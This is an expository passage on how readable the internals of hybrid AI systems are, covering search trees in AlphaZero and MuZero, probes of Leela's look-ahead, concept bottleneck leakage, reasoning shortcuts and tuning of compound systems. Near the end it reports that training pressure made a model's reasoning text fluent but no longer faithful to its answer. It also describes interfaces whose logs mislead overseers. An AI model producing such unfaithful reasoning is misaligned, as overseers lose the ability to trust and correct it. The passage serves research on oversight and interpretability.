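Other work moves knowledge out of the readable system. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues, who gave traces of ACT-R's decisions to the language model Llama 2. They tested whether Llama 2's internal vectors could predict ACT-R's expert choices, and whether further training could transfer ACT-R's knowledge to the model. If the transfer succeeds, engineers still have the original traces, but the trained model doesn't have to produce traces of its own decisions.

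### When memory holds text or vectors

Memory in CoALA is usually text, which people can read easily, but its effect on later decisions is less clear. Soar's item "user, preference, cyberpunk" either matches a rule's condition or doesn't. A note such as "seemed to enjoy moody science fiction lately" has no fixed effect, because the language model interprets it anew each time, and a replacement model may interpret it differently.

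Text notes can also remain in memory after the reasons for them no longer hold. Soar withdraws the proposal to move forward when an obstacle appears, but a text note that the path is clear stays until something deletes it. Sumers and colleagues found that researchers had paid little attention to changing and deleting memories in language agents. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises CoALA for lacking separate rules for how facts and experiences should persist. A research finding should stay until newer evidence replaces it, while a memory of yesterday's conversation should fade unless it becomes part of a lasting pattern.

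Vectors need translating before people can read them. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* trains probes on the internal vectors of OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The probes are trained to recover the states of objects and actions so that a cognitive architecture can use those states as symbols.

An overseer can steer the robot by editing the symbols in working memory only if the architecture uses them to choose the robot's movements. If OpenVLA still chooses the movements from its own vectors, changing "the gripper is empty" to "the gripper is holding a cup" wouldn't affect what the network does next.

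## What can be read from a network that guides a search?

Soar proposes and rates its options with rules that people can read. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, uses a neural network for this and a search program to explore the options. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). An engineer can log every position the search visits and every number the network returns. The engineer can use this log to explain how those numbers led to AlphaZero's move, but not why the network returned them.

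### One step of AlphaZero's search

The search builds a tree, with the current position at the root and possible moves as branches. Each simulation follows branches down from the root until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The program then updates the average value of every move on that path. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move it played. The search and the network are tightly interleaved, because each evaluation affects which position the next simulation reaches and sends to the network.

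On the way down, the program always picks the move with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average value the search has found after the move so far, *P* is the network's probability for the move, and *n* is the number of times the search has tried it. *N* is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. Silver and colleagues state the rule only in words. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula, which is used in AlphaZero's successor, MuZero. In MuZero, *c* rises slowly with *N* and is about 1.26 after 100 visits.

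Suppose that *N* is 100, *c* is 1.5, and values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability, *P* | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Visits, *n* | 60 | 5 |
| Average value, *Q* | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Second term | 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 61 = 0.15 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 10 / 6 = 0.25 |
| Score | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The search tries B next. If the next three visits to B each return 0.35, B's average drops to 0.475 and its score to 0.644. A's score has meanwhile risen to 0.650, so the search goes back to A unless another move scores higher.

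In competition, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. If it had stopped after the first 100 visits, it would have played A, even though B had the higher average value. An engineer can reconstruct that decision exactly from the stored numbers and see that B's average came from only five visits.

### What the tree leaves out

AlphaZero's search uses the real rules of chess to compute each new position, so a person can set up any position in the tree on a board. If someone asks why AlphaZero rejected move B, an engineer can show the replies it searched and the value it gave each resulting position. The tree doesn't show why the network valued a position at 0.35, or why it gave move A six times the probability of move B.

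Averaging makes the values harder to trace. In the 2016 version of Stockfish, the value of a move came from a single position at the end of the best line of play. The program scored that position by adding up weighted features such as king safety, so an engineer could inspect it to see which features mattered. AlphaZero averages the values of all the positions it has examined after a move, so no single position determines the result. According to Silver and colleagues, averaging helps AlphaZero play well because the network's errors tend to cancel out.

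The tree also contains very little about moves to which the network gives a low probability. Suppose move C has a probability of 0.001 and the search hasn't tried it. In the version Schrittwieser and colleagues describe, an untried move starts with a *Q* of 0, so C scores 1.5 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.015. C's score would reach 0.65 only after about 188,000 visits to the position. If C is a brilliant move, the log of an 800-simulation search would show that the network gave it a low probability, but not that this was a mistake.

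Like Soar's log, the search also contains far more than a person could read. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second in its match against Stockfish, or nearly five million in the minute it had for each move.

### Teaching grandmasters from rejected lines

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can recover many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. But these probes can only find concepts that someone has already thought of and labelled.

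Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used the search tree to look for concepts that people might not have. They took a line of play that AlphaZero chose and compared it with lines it rejected. Let *z*⁺(t) be the network's activations t moves into the chosen line, and *z*⁻(t) its activations at the same depth in a rejected one. They searched for a vector *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

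*v*·*z*⁺(t) ≥ *v*·*z*⁻(t) at every depth t

A vector that satisfies this inequality may represent what made the chosen line better, whether that is something familiar, such as gaining space, or something new. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. Comparing the chosen line with several rejected ones makes it less likely that *v* reflects a coincidence.

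Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero, using positions that illustrated it. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts didn't seem more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

They then tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters. Each player tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

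| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to attack a knight, tempting Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice a queen later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying the solutions, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

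This evidence is encouraging but limited. The percentages work out to 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after, and the fourth player improved by a single puzzle. The study had no control group, the later puzzles may have been easier, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues showed that strengthening a concept's vector inside the network can improve AlphaZero's play on matching puzzles, but they showed this for known strategic themes, not for the new concepts.

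The players improved without being given a definition of the concept, so an overseer might also learn to anticipate some of a system's decisions from well-chosen examples, even when nobody can write down the rule behind those decisions.

### MuZero's private version of the game

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game. MuZero learns a substitute, which makes it suitable for tasks where nobody can supply an exact simulator. One network, *h*, converts what MuZero observes into a latent state *s*. A second, *g*, takes a latent state and a possible action *a* and predicts the next latent state:

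*s*(0) = *h*(observations)  and  *s*(k) = *g*(*s*(k−1), *a*(k))

The second network also predicts any immediate reward, such as points in a video game. A third network turns each latent state into move probabilities and a value, which the search uses much as AlphaZero's search does.

MuZero learns to predict moves, values and rewards. Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that its latent states need not match the real state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct it. The program excludes illegal moves only at the root of the search tree, and the search can continue past the end of a game. Even so, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly better at Go.

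MuZero's tree still contains visits, values and named moves. Because the moves are named, an engineer can replay any branch of a chess search on a real board. This shows the resulting position, but not what MuZero's latent state contains. If the latent state still carried traces of a bishop that Black had captured two moves earlier, the engineer couldn't detect them from the tree or the board. For a task without a simulator, the engineer can't replay the branch at all.

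*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the total reward MuZero predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward those actions actually earned. The experiments used 80 agents trained on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout.

The predictions were almost perfect over very short horizons and worsened with each additional step. They were also worse for actions the agent was unlikely to take. He et al. then removed the network's move probabilities, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising, and estimated values by simulating further steps in the learned model. This search failed completely on the spacecraft and Breakout tasks. In MuZero, the move probabilities apparently help keep the search away from situations that the learned model predicts poorly.

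The model is least reliable on branches the agent rarely takes, which makes it hard to use the tree to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This finding comes from three small tasks and may not carry over to larger ones. In Go, MuZero's learned model supported searches of up to ten seconds per move as well as AlphaZero's perfect model did, although MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second.

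### Planning without a tree

Training can move some of the planning from the tree into the network. After each game, AlphaZero adjusts its network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σₐ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

along with a small penalty on large weights. The first term makes the value *v* a better prediction of the game's result *z*. The second makes the network's move probabilities *p* more like π, the share of visits each move received in the search. The network therefore learns to anticipate what the search would conclude. MuZero played Atari games well even when it used the network's favourite move without searching further, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search.

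It might have done so by memorising useful patterns or by learning to look ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated this in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero. They switched off the outer search and studied the network that proposes moves. This network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 puzzles they selected about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't.

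In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. To choose the knight move by looking ahead, Leela must account for the rook's later move. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version, such as one with an extra piece. They copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much this reduced the odds Leela gave the correct first move.

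The destination square of the third move, h4 in this example, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in a layer two-thirds of the way through the network reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the most influential other square had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%.

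Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that passes information from the third move's destination back to the first's. Cutting that connection alone had a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 in the same part of the network. A simple probe could identify the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained network.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult puzzles, but it doesn't describe the algorithm or show whether Leela compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela does compare lines, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

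### Finding the right move and playing another

An overseer who can decode a network's plan may still predict the wrong action. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out, for each of the 15 layers in Leela's network, which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. In nearly half of them, the right move forced checkmate.

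Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. The later layers favoured safer moves, but the correct move was usually a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change corrected 519 wrong answers and made 129 correct answers wrong.

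By the six tests for an interface, the decoded plan is readable but doesn't reliably drive what follows. The outer search helps because, in 97% of these puzzles, the network gave a higher value to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move it chose. Comparing the two positions in the search would usually expose the mistake, and Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine recovered the correct moves given enough time.

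### Changing a plan inside a network

Plans inside a network can also be open to intervention. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network has three layers and runs three rounds of internal computation before each move, but it has no search program or explicit model of the game.

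Bush and colleagues guessed that the network stores a plan square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes worked far better on the network's activations than on the board alone. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the network had extra time to compute, and seemed to grow both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

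To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as the path to take. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, with random vectors for comparison.

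| Layer changed | Player's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Finding a plan in a network's activations takes much more work than reading AlphaZero's tree. The researchers had to guess which concepts to look for, train probes on 3,000 games and confirm the result by intervening. It helped that the network's activations are laid out in the same 8-by-8 grid as the game. A network that plans a business deal or a piece of software has no such grid to guide the search.

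### When a program checks every step

In chess, a wrong value from the network can lead to a bad move, but in mathematics engineers can arrange the loop so that a wrong suggestion only wastes time. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a symbolic engine that deduces facts about geometric figures. The system solved 25 of 30 recent olympiad-level problems.

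*AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the loop, which starts with the engine deducing everything it can from the facts it has. If that doesn't prove the result, the language model proposes a new point to add to the figure, because the engine can't introduce new objects itself. The engine then deduces again, and the loop repeats until the engine proves the result.

In a simple example, the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB equals AC. Suppose the engine gets stuck, and the model proposes adding a point D at the midpoint of BC. The engine can now deduce that BD equals CD, so triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides. The triangles are therefore congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

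The model sends the engine the message "let D be the midpoint of BC", which anyone who knows some geometry can read. Nothing records why the model chose the midpoint, but the proof doesn't depend on the reason. If the model had proposed a useless point, the engine would have deduced some irrelevant facts and requested another point.

The successor, AlphaGeometry2, runs several search trees that share what they find. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that it solved 84% of the geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2000 and 2024, up from 54% for the original. Because the trees share facts, a log of only one tree may not show where a fact came from. Someone can still check every step of the finished proof without knowing this.

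AlphaProof applies the same principle to other areas of mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as inspired by AlphaZero. Instead of a chessboard, it uses Lean, a proof assistant, or program that checks mathematical arguments written in a formal language. A position is a list of things still to prove, and a move is a proof step. Lean either rejects the step or returns what is left to prove, and the proof is finished when nothing is left.

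### What the check certifies

When Lean accepts a proof, it certifies that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms the proof uses. A person doesn't have to understand the network, or even read the proof, to rely on that. This is a much stronger guarantee than AlphaZero's simulator provides, because the rules of chess determine whether a move is legal but not whether it is good.

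The guarantee covers only the statement that someone gave to Lean, which may not be the one they meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one from another never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A mathematician who forgets this may write a formula that means something different from the version on paper. A careless assumption can be worse. If a theorem begins "let *n* be a natural number less than 0", Lean will accept a valid proof of any conclusion, including 1 = 2, because no such number exists.

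A search program can't detect that such a proof isn't what people wanted. It may even find the proof quickly, since an impossible assumption makes it very short. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof worked on them. This is a sensible place for human attention, because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. Automatic translation would save work but add a step that Lean can't check against the original wording. Some problems can't be translated at all. AlphaGeometry2's formal language, for example, covers 88% of the olympiad geometry problems that Chervonyi and colleagues considered.

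## Does an interface keep its meaning when the parts are trained together?

Lean's definitions don't change while AlphaProof trains, so a formal statement means the same before and after. An interface between two neural networks has no such fixed definitions. If engineers train both networks for the quality of the final answer, a value named "bone spur" can come to stand for something else, and the answers may improve as it does. Labels for the intermediate values make this change in meaning less likely, but they are expensive and don't rule it out.

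### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts from its input, then predicts its answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. A network *g* scores ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and a smaller network *f* turns the ten scores into a severity grade from 0 to 3. If a radiologist thinks a supposed bone spur is only an image artefact, she can change that score and *f* will recompute the grade. Another model in the paper identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

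Both models are pipelines with a single handover, and Koh and colleagues trained them in three ways. In the table, *x* is the image, *c* is the set of true concepts according to human annotators, and *y* is the correct answer. *L*_C measures the errors in the concepts, and *L*_Y measures the errors in the answer.

| Training | What *g* minimises | What *f* minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | *L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*) | *L*_Y(*f*(*c*), *y*) |
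| Sequential | *L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*) | *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*), with *g* fixed |
| Joint | *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ*L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*) | The same sum |

With independent training, *f* learns from the true concepts and receives *g*'s predictions only when the model is in use. With sequential training, *f* learns from *g*'s predictions, including the mistakes. With joint training, errors in the final answer also change *g*, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. If λ is zero, the concept labels have no effect on training.

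| Training | Error in knee grade | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3%, using probes |

On these figures, joint training looks like the best choice. It closes more than half of the gap to an ordinary network on birds, and its concepts are as accurate as those from the other methods. Its drawback appears when someone corrects a concept.

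Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model was the most accurate, presumably because its *f* was trained on true concepts. On birds, corrections improved the independent and sequential models but not the joint one. A joint knee model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when they corrected its concepts.

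Part of the trouble with birds was that the joint model's *f* read raw scores, so the researchers had to pick a somewhat arbitrary number to stand for "yes". A version that read probabilities responded better to corrections, but it got 22.4% of species wrong instead of 19.9%.

### Information hidden in the scores

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain what can go wrong with an animal classifier whose concepts include "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so these concepts can't distinguish them. But *g* can learn to score them slightly differently, as in these invented numbers:

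| Animal | Fur | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Dog | 0.95 | 0.97 |

All four scores are good predictions, and *f* can identify the animal by checking which is higher. Now suppose a user looks at a photo of a dog and correctly confirms that it has fur. The software sets "fur" to 1.00, which is higher than 0.97, so the answer changes from "dog" to "cat".

This is concept leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

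I(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

where *ĉ* is the set of scores, *c* is the set of yes-or-no concepts, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If cats and dogs are equally common, knowing "fur: yes, tail: yes" leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and knowing the scores leaves none, so the leak is 1 bit. The data-processing inequality still holds, because everything *f* learns about the animal crosses the interface. An engineer who records the full scores has a complete log. One who records only "yes" and "yes" has missed a side path in the decimals.

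Joint training encourages this leakage, since a small distortion in the concepts adds little to the concept error and can improve the answer a lot. However, leakage also occurs when *g* is trained on the concepts alone. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Neither the training data nor the test data contained any 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A model limited to those values would be right half the time. With sequential training, theirs was right 69% of the time, because its concept scores still reflected how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5.

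Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A network given the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875, while the jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third number.

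Havasi and colleagues repeated the bird task with different values of λ. They counted a model's concepts as correct only if it got all 112 attributes right. A "hard" model passes along yes-or-no values instead of scores.

| Model | Species right | All attributes right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, λ = 1 | 75.4% | 47.7% |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% |
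| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.7% | 81.4% |

The model in the third row identifies species about as well as any of the others, but its description of the bird almost always contains at least one error. The jointly and sequentially trained models also got worse as the researchers corrected more concepts, and still made mistakes when given every true concept.

### Remedies for leakage

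Passing on only yes-or-no values removes the decimals, but it can also remove useful information. Havasi and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by predicting the concepts one after another, so that the model could learn, for instance, that fur and scales don't go together (last row of the table). Their method took roughly five times as much training time as the ordinary models on birds, and seven times as much on a task with hospital records. Yes-or-no values also aren't completely safe. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together carry a surprising amount of information about an image.

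Other remedies keep the scores and penalise extra information in them. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise the information the concepts carry about the image while rewarding what they contribute to the answer. In a jointly trained bird model, this lowered a standard leakage score from 4.69 to 2.00 and raised accuracy from 70.8% to 72.6%. But when they removed the most useful half of the concepts, the leakage score was 16.29 without the penalty and 13.23 with it, so a good list of concepts evidently matters more than the penalty. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a 30% reduction in leakage from a similar penalty. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains a model so that each concept's internal representation is predictable from the concept alone.

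A low leakage score can mean that a model isn't using its concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) introduced two leakage scores, one for extra information about the answer and one for extra information about other concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both to four designs. One design scored almost zero because it predicted the answer straight from the image without using its concepts, so editing them would not have changed the answer.

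*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that is harder to pass by accident. The test is to retrain a model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so the labels reveal nothing about the image or the answer. If the retrained model still predicts the answer well, information about the answer must be leaking through some other route. On this test and a second one, the paper's own design showed no leakage, while an older design that reads continuous concept scores leaked strongly.

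Not everyone wants to eliminate leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will be inaccurate. With only 22 bird attributes, a model with minimal leakage identified 47.6% of species. A model with the same attributes and 500 unlabelled values identified 73.3%, and its attributes were about as accurate. Its training included the objective

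*L*_int = the error in the answer after someone replaces every predicted concept with the true one

and corrections then improved its answers.

That objective covers only the case where a user corrects everything, but people are more likely to fix two or three obvious mistakes. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird models on 80 sets of 50 attributes and corrected the attributes in 512 different orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's objective, correcting all 50 attributes helped slightly on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any correction that increases the error reduced this to 51.4% and made the worst harm much smaller, with accuracy still around 78%.

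The average harms were small even before the extra penalty, and a model that is right 73% of the time may well be more useful than one that is right 48%. Still, 500 unlabelled values are a large side path. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users can't reconstruct such a model's full reasoning from its concepts, but points out that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain any model's decision. Someone overseeing the model needs to know that the list is incomplete and to test corrections a few at a time before relying on them.

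### Right answers from wrong concepts

Concept labels are a lot of work. The bird dataset has 11,788 photos and 312 attributes, or about 3.7 million yes-or-no labels. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, offers a way to do without them. A network estimates the probability of each concept, and rules that people wrote calculate the answer. In a standard exercise, the system sees two handwritten digits and has to add them. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, explain that training uses only the correct sum, without labels for the digits. When the rules give one answer for each combination of concepts *c*, the probability of an answer *y* is

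p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*c* | *x*), over every combination *c* for which the rules give *y*

Concepts can lose their intended meaning even though the rules are explicit and never change. The simplest case is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Many staircases have a light with a switch at each end. In a simple installation, the light is on if exactly one switch is up.

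Suppose a network looks at photos of the two switches and learns only from whether the light was on. If it gives the switches probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ of being up, the rule calculates

p(on) = *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂

Replacing *p*₁ with 1 − *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 1 − *p*₂ swaps the two terms and leaves the total unchanged. A network that reads every "up" as "down" and vice versa therefore gets the same training score as a correct one, however many photos it is trained on.

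| Actual switches | Light | Network's reading | Answer | Answer after correcting switch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down, down | Off | Up, up | Off | On |
| Down, up | On | Up, down | On | Off |
| Up, down | On | Down, up | On | Off |
| Up, up | Off | Down, down | Off | On |

Every answer in the fourth column is right, although every reading in the third is wrong. If an overseer notices that the reading for switch 1 is wrong and corrects only that one, the answer becomes wrong in all four cases. Correcting both readings would make it right again. Rounding the scores to yes or no doesn't help, because the words have the wrong meanings and the decimals hold no hidden information.

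Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning a way of assigning concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. Their example is a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The car can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time, though its log would contain red lights that weren't there. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive into a pedestrian.

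### What allows a shortcut, and what it costs to remove one

According to Marconato and colleagues, four things determine which shortcuts exist: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective, and the structure of the network that reads the concepts. They also give a way to count the shortcuts. Let *g* now stand for the true concepts in an example, let β be the rules that turn concepts into an answer, and let α be a fixed way of misreading (or correctly reading) the concepts. Then α fits the training data perfectly if

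β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination *g* in the data

The staircase example has four combinations of switch positions. The network can read each one as either of the two combinations that give the same light, so 2⁴ = 16 readings fit. One is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts. The table repeats this count for the main remedies analysed.

| Remedy | What it requires | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|---|
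| None | Nothing | 15 |
| Give every situation a distinct reading, by training the system to reconstruct the photo | A reconstruction network | 3 |
| Add a task, such as predicting an alarm that sounds if both switches are up | Answers for the extra task | 3 |
| Read each switch separately | An input that splits into parts | 1 |
| Label switch 1 in all four combinations | Concept labels from people | 0 |

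Reading the switches separately takes little effort and removes every shortcut except the complete inversion. The alarm rules out the inversion, because "up, up" and "down, down" then have different consequences. But when only one switch is up, the network can still confuse which one it is. Labels for switch 1 are enough to determine the readings of both switches, since the rule then gives switch 2.

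Real tasks are less tidy, and a remedy that works for one set of rules may do little for another. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as two digits that can be swapped without violating any sum in the training data. People could look for these symmetries before training. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review about a dozen remedies and conclude that finding an effective one without much annotation is still an open problem.

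If engineers can't remove a shortcut, it would still help if the system reported that two readings fit equally well. For the staircase, it should give a 50% chance that its readings are right and a 50% chance that both are inverted. DeepProbLog can't express this because it treats the concepts as independent. If each switch had its own 50% chance of being up, the rule would always give the light a 50% chance of being on, and the system would lose its accuracy. The 2025 review covers methods that can represent this doubt, including ensembles, which combine several networks. With these methods, an overseer would know not to trust the concepts, but she wouldn't know which reading is correct.

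### Modules that don't do what their names say

Neural module networks have more interfaces than a concept bottleneck model. They answer a question by assembling small networks, each with a named job, so the layout looks like an explanation of the answer. To answer "Are there two dogs in the picture?", a "find" module might mark the dogs, a "count" module might count the marks, and a third module might compare the total with two.

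Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked whether modules did what their names describe, using one dataset of questions about text and another of statements about pairs of images. The intermediate outputs often differed from what people would expect, even though the systems were accurate overall. This can happen in the example above if "find" marks one dog and a dog-shaped cushion, and "count" has learned to ignore cushions. The final answer is still correct, so training on it does not correct either module.

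Subramanian and colleagues made the modules much more faithful, with little loss of accuracy, by supervising their intermediate outputs and choosing simpler designs for some of them. For example, a "count" module that can only add up marks can't correct errors made by "find". Similarly, in the staircase example, limiting what the network could do removed most of the shortcuts, but removing the last one required some labels.

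Sinha and colleagues note that most frameworks supervise only the final output. DomiKnowS is an exception. It lets a developer define a separate error for each concept and train all the concepts along with the final task. Developers then need labels only for the concepts they most want to protect.

### Tuning a compound system for its final score

Engineers have good reasons to tune a compound AI system as a whole. Zaharia and colleagues pointed out that in a RAG system, the language model should ideally learn to write queries that suit its retriever, and the retriever should learn to prefer documents that suit the model. Tuning can change the components' prompts, their weights or both. An engineer can read a new prompt and compare it with the old one, but she can't read weights that way, so she has to judge a change in them from the messages the components exchange.

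Messages between language models can stop meaning what they say, even when they are in words. Suppose a maintenance assistant learns that adding "torque table" to any query about fans brings up the right manual. The query is still readable English, but it no longer describes what the assistant is looking for. Like the user who confirmed that the dog had fur, an engineer who deletes the phrase will make a sensible correction and get a worse answer.

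How often this happens in practice is an open question. Developers usually judge tuning by the final score, which can't reveal it. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) comes fairly close to testing this with agents that learn to cook together in a simulated kitchen. Each agent has a concept bottleneck, and jointly trained agents earned about as much reward as sequentially trained ones. Replacing the agents' concept estimates with the true values reduced performance very slightly, which suggests a small leak. However, these agents had concept labels, which the messages in a tuned RAG system usually lack. The experiment by Anwar and colleagues is less encouraging. Training pressure on a single model's reasoning text left the text fluent but no longer a guide to the answer.

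Engineers could measure the effect without new theory. They could show people a sample of messages from before and after tuning, ask what the next component should do with each one, and compare the answers with what the component actually does. They could also make small factual corrections to the messages and see whether the final answers improve. Replacing one tuned component with its untuned version is an easier check, but a drop in the score wouldn't prove that the messages no longer had their stated meaning, since the tuned version might simply be better at its job. If two networks share a latent vector, as in some robots, there is no stated meaning to compare with.

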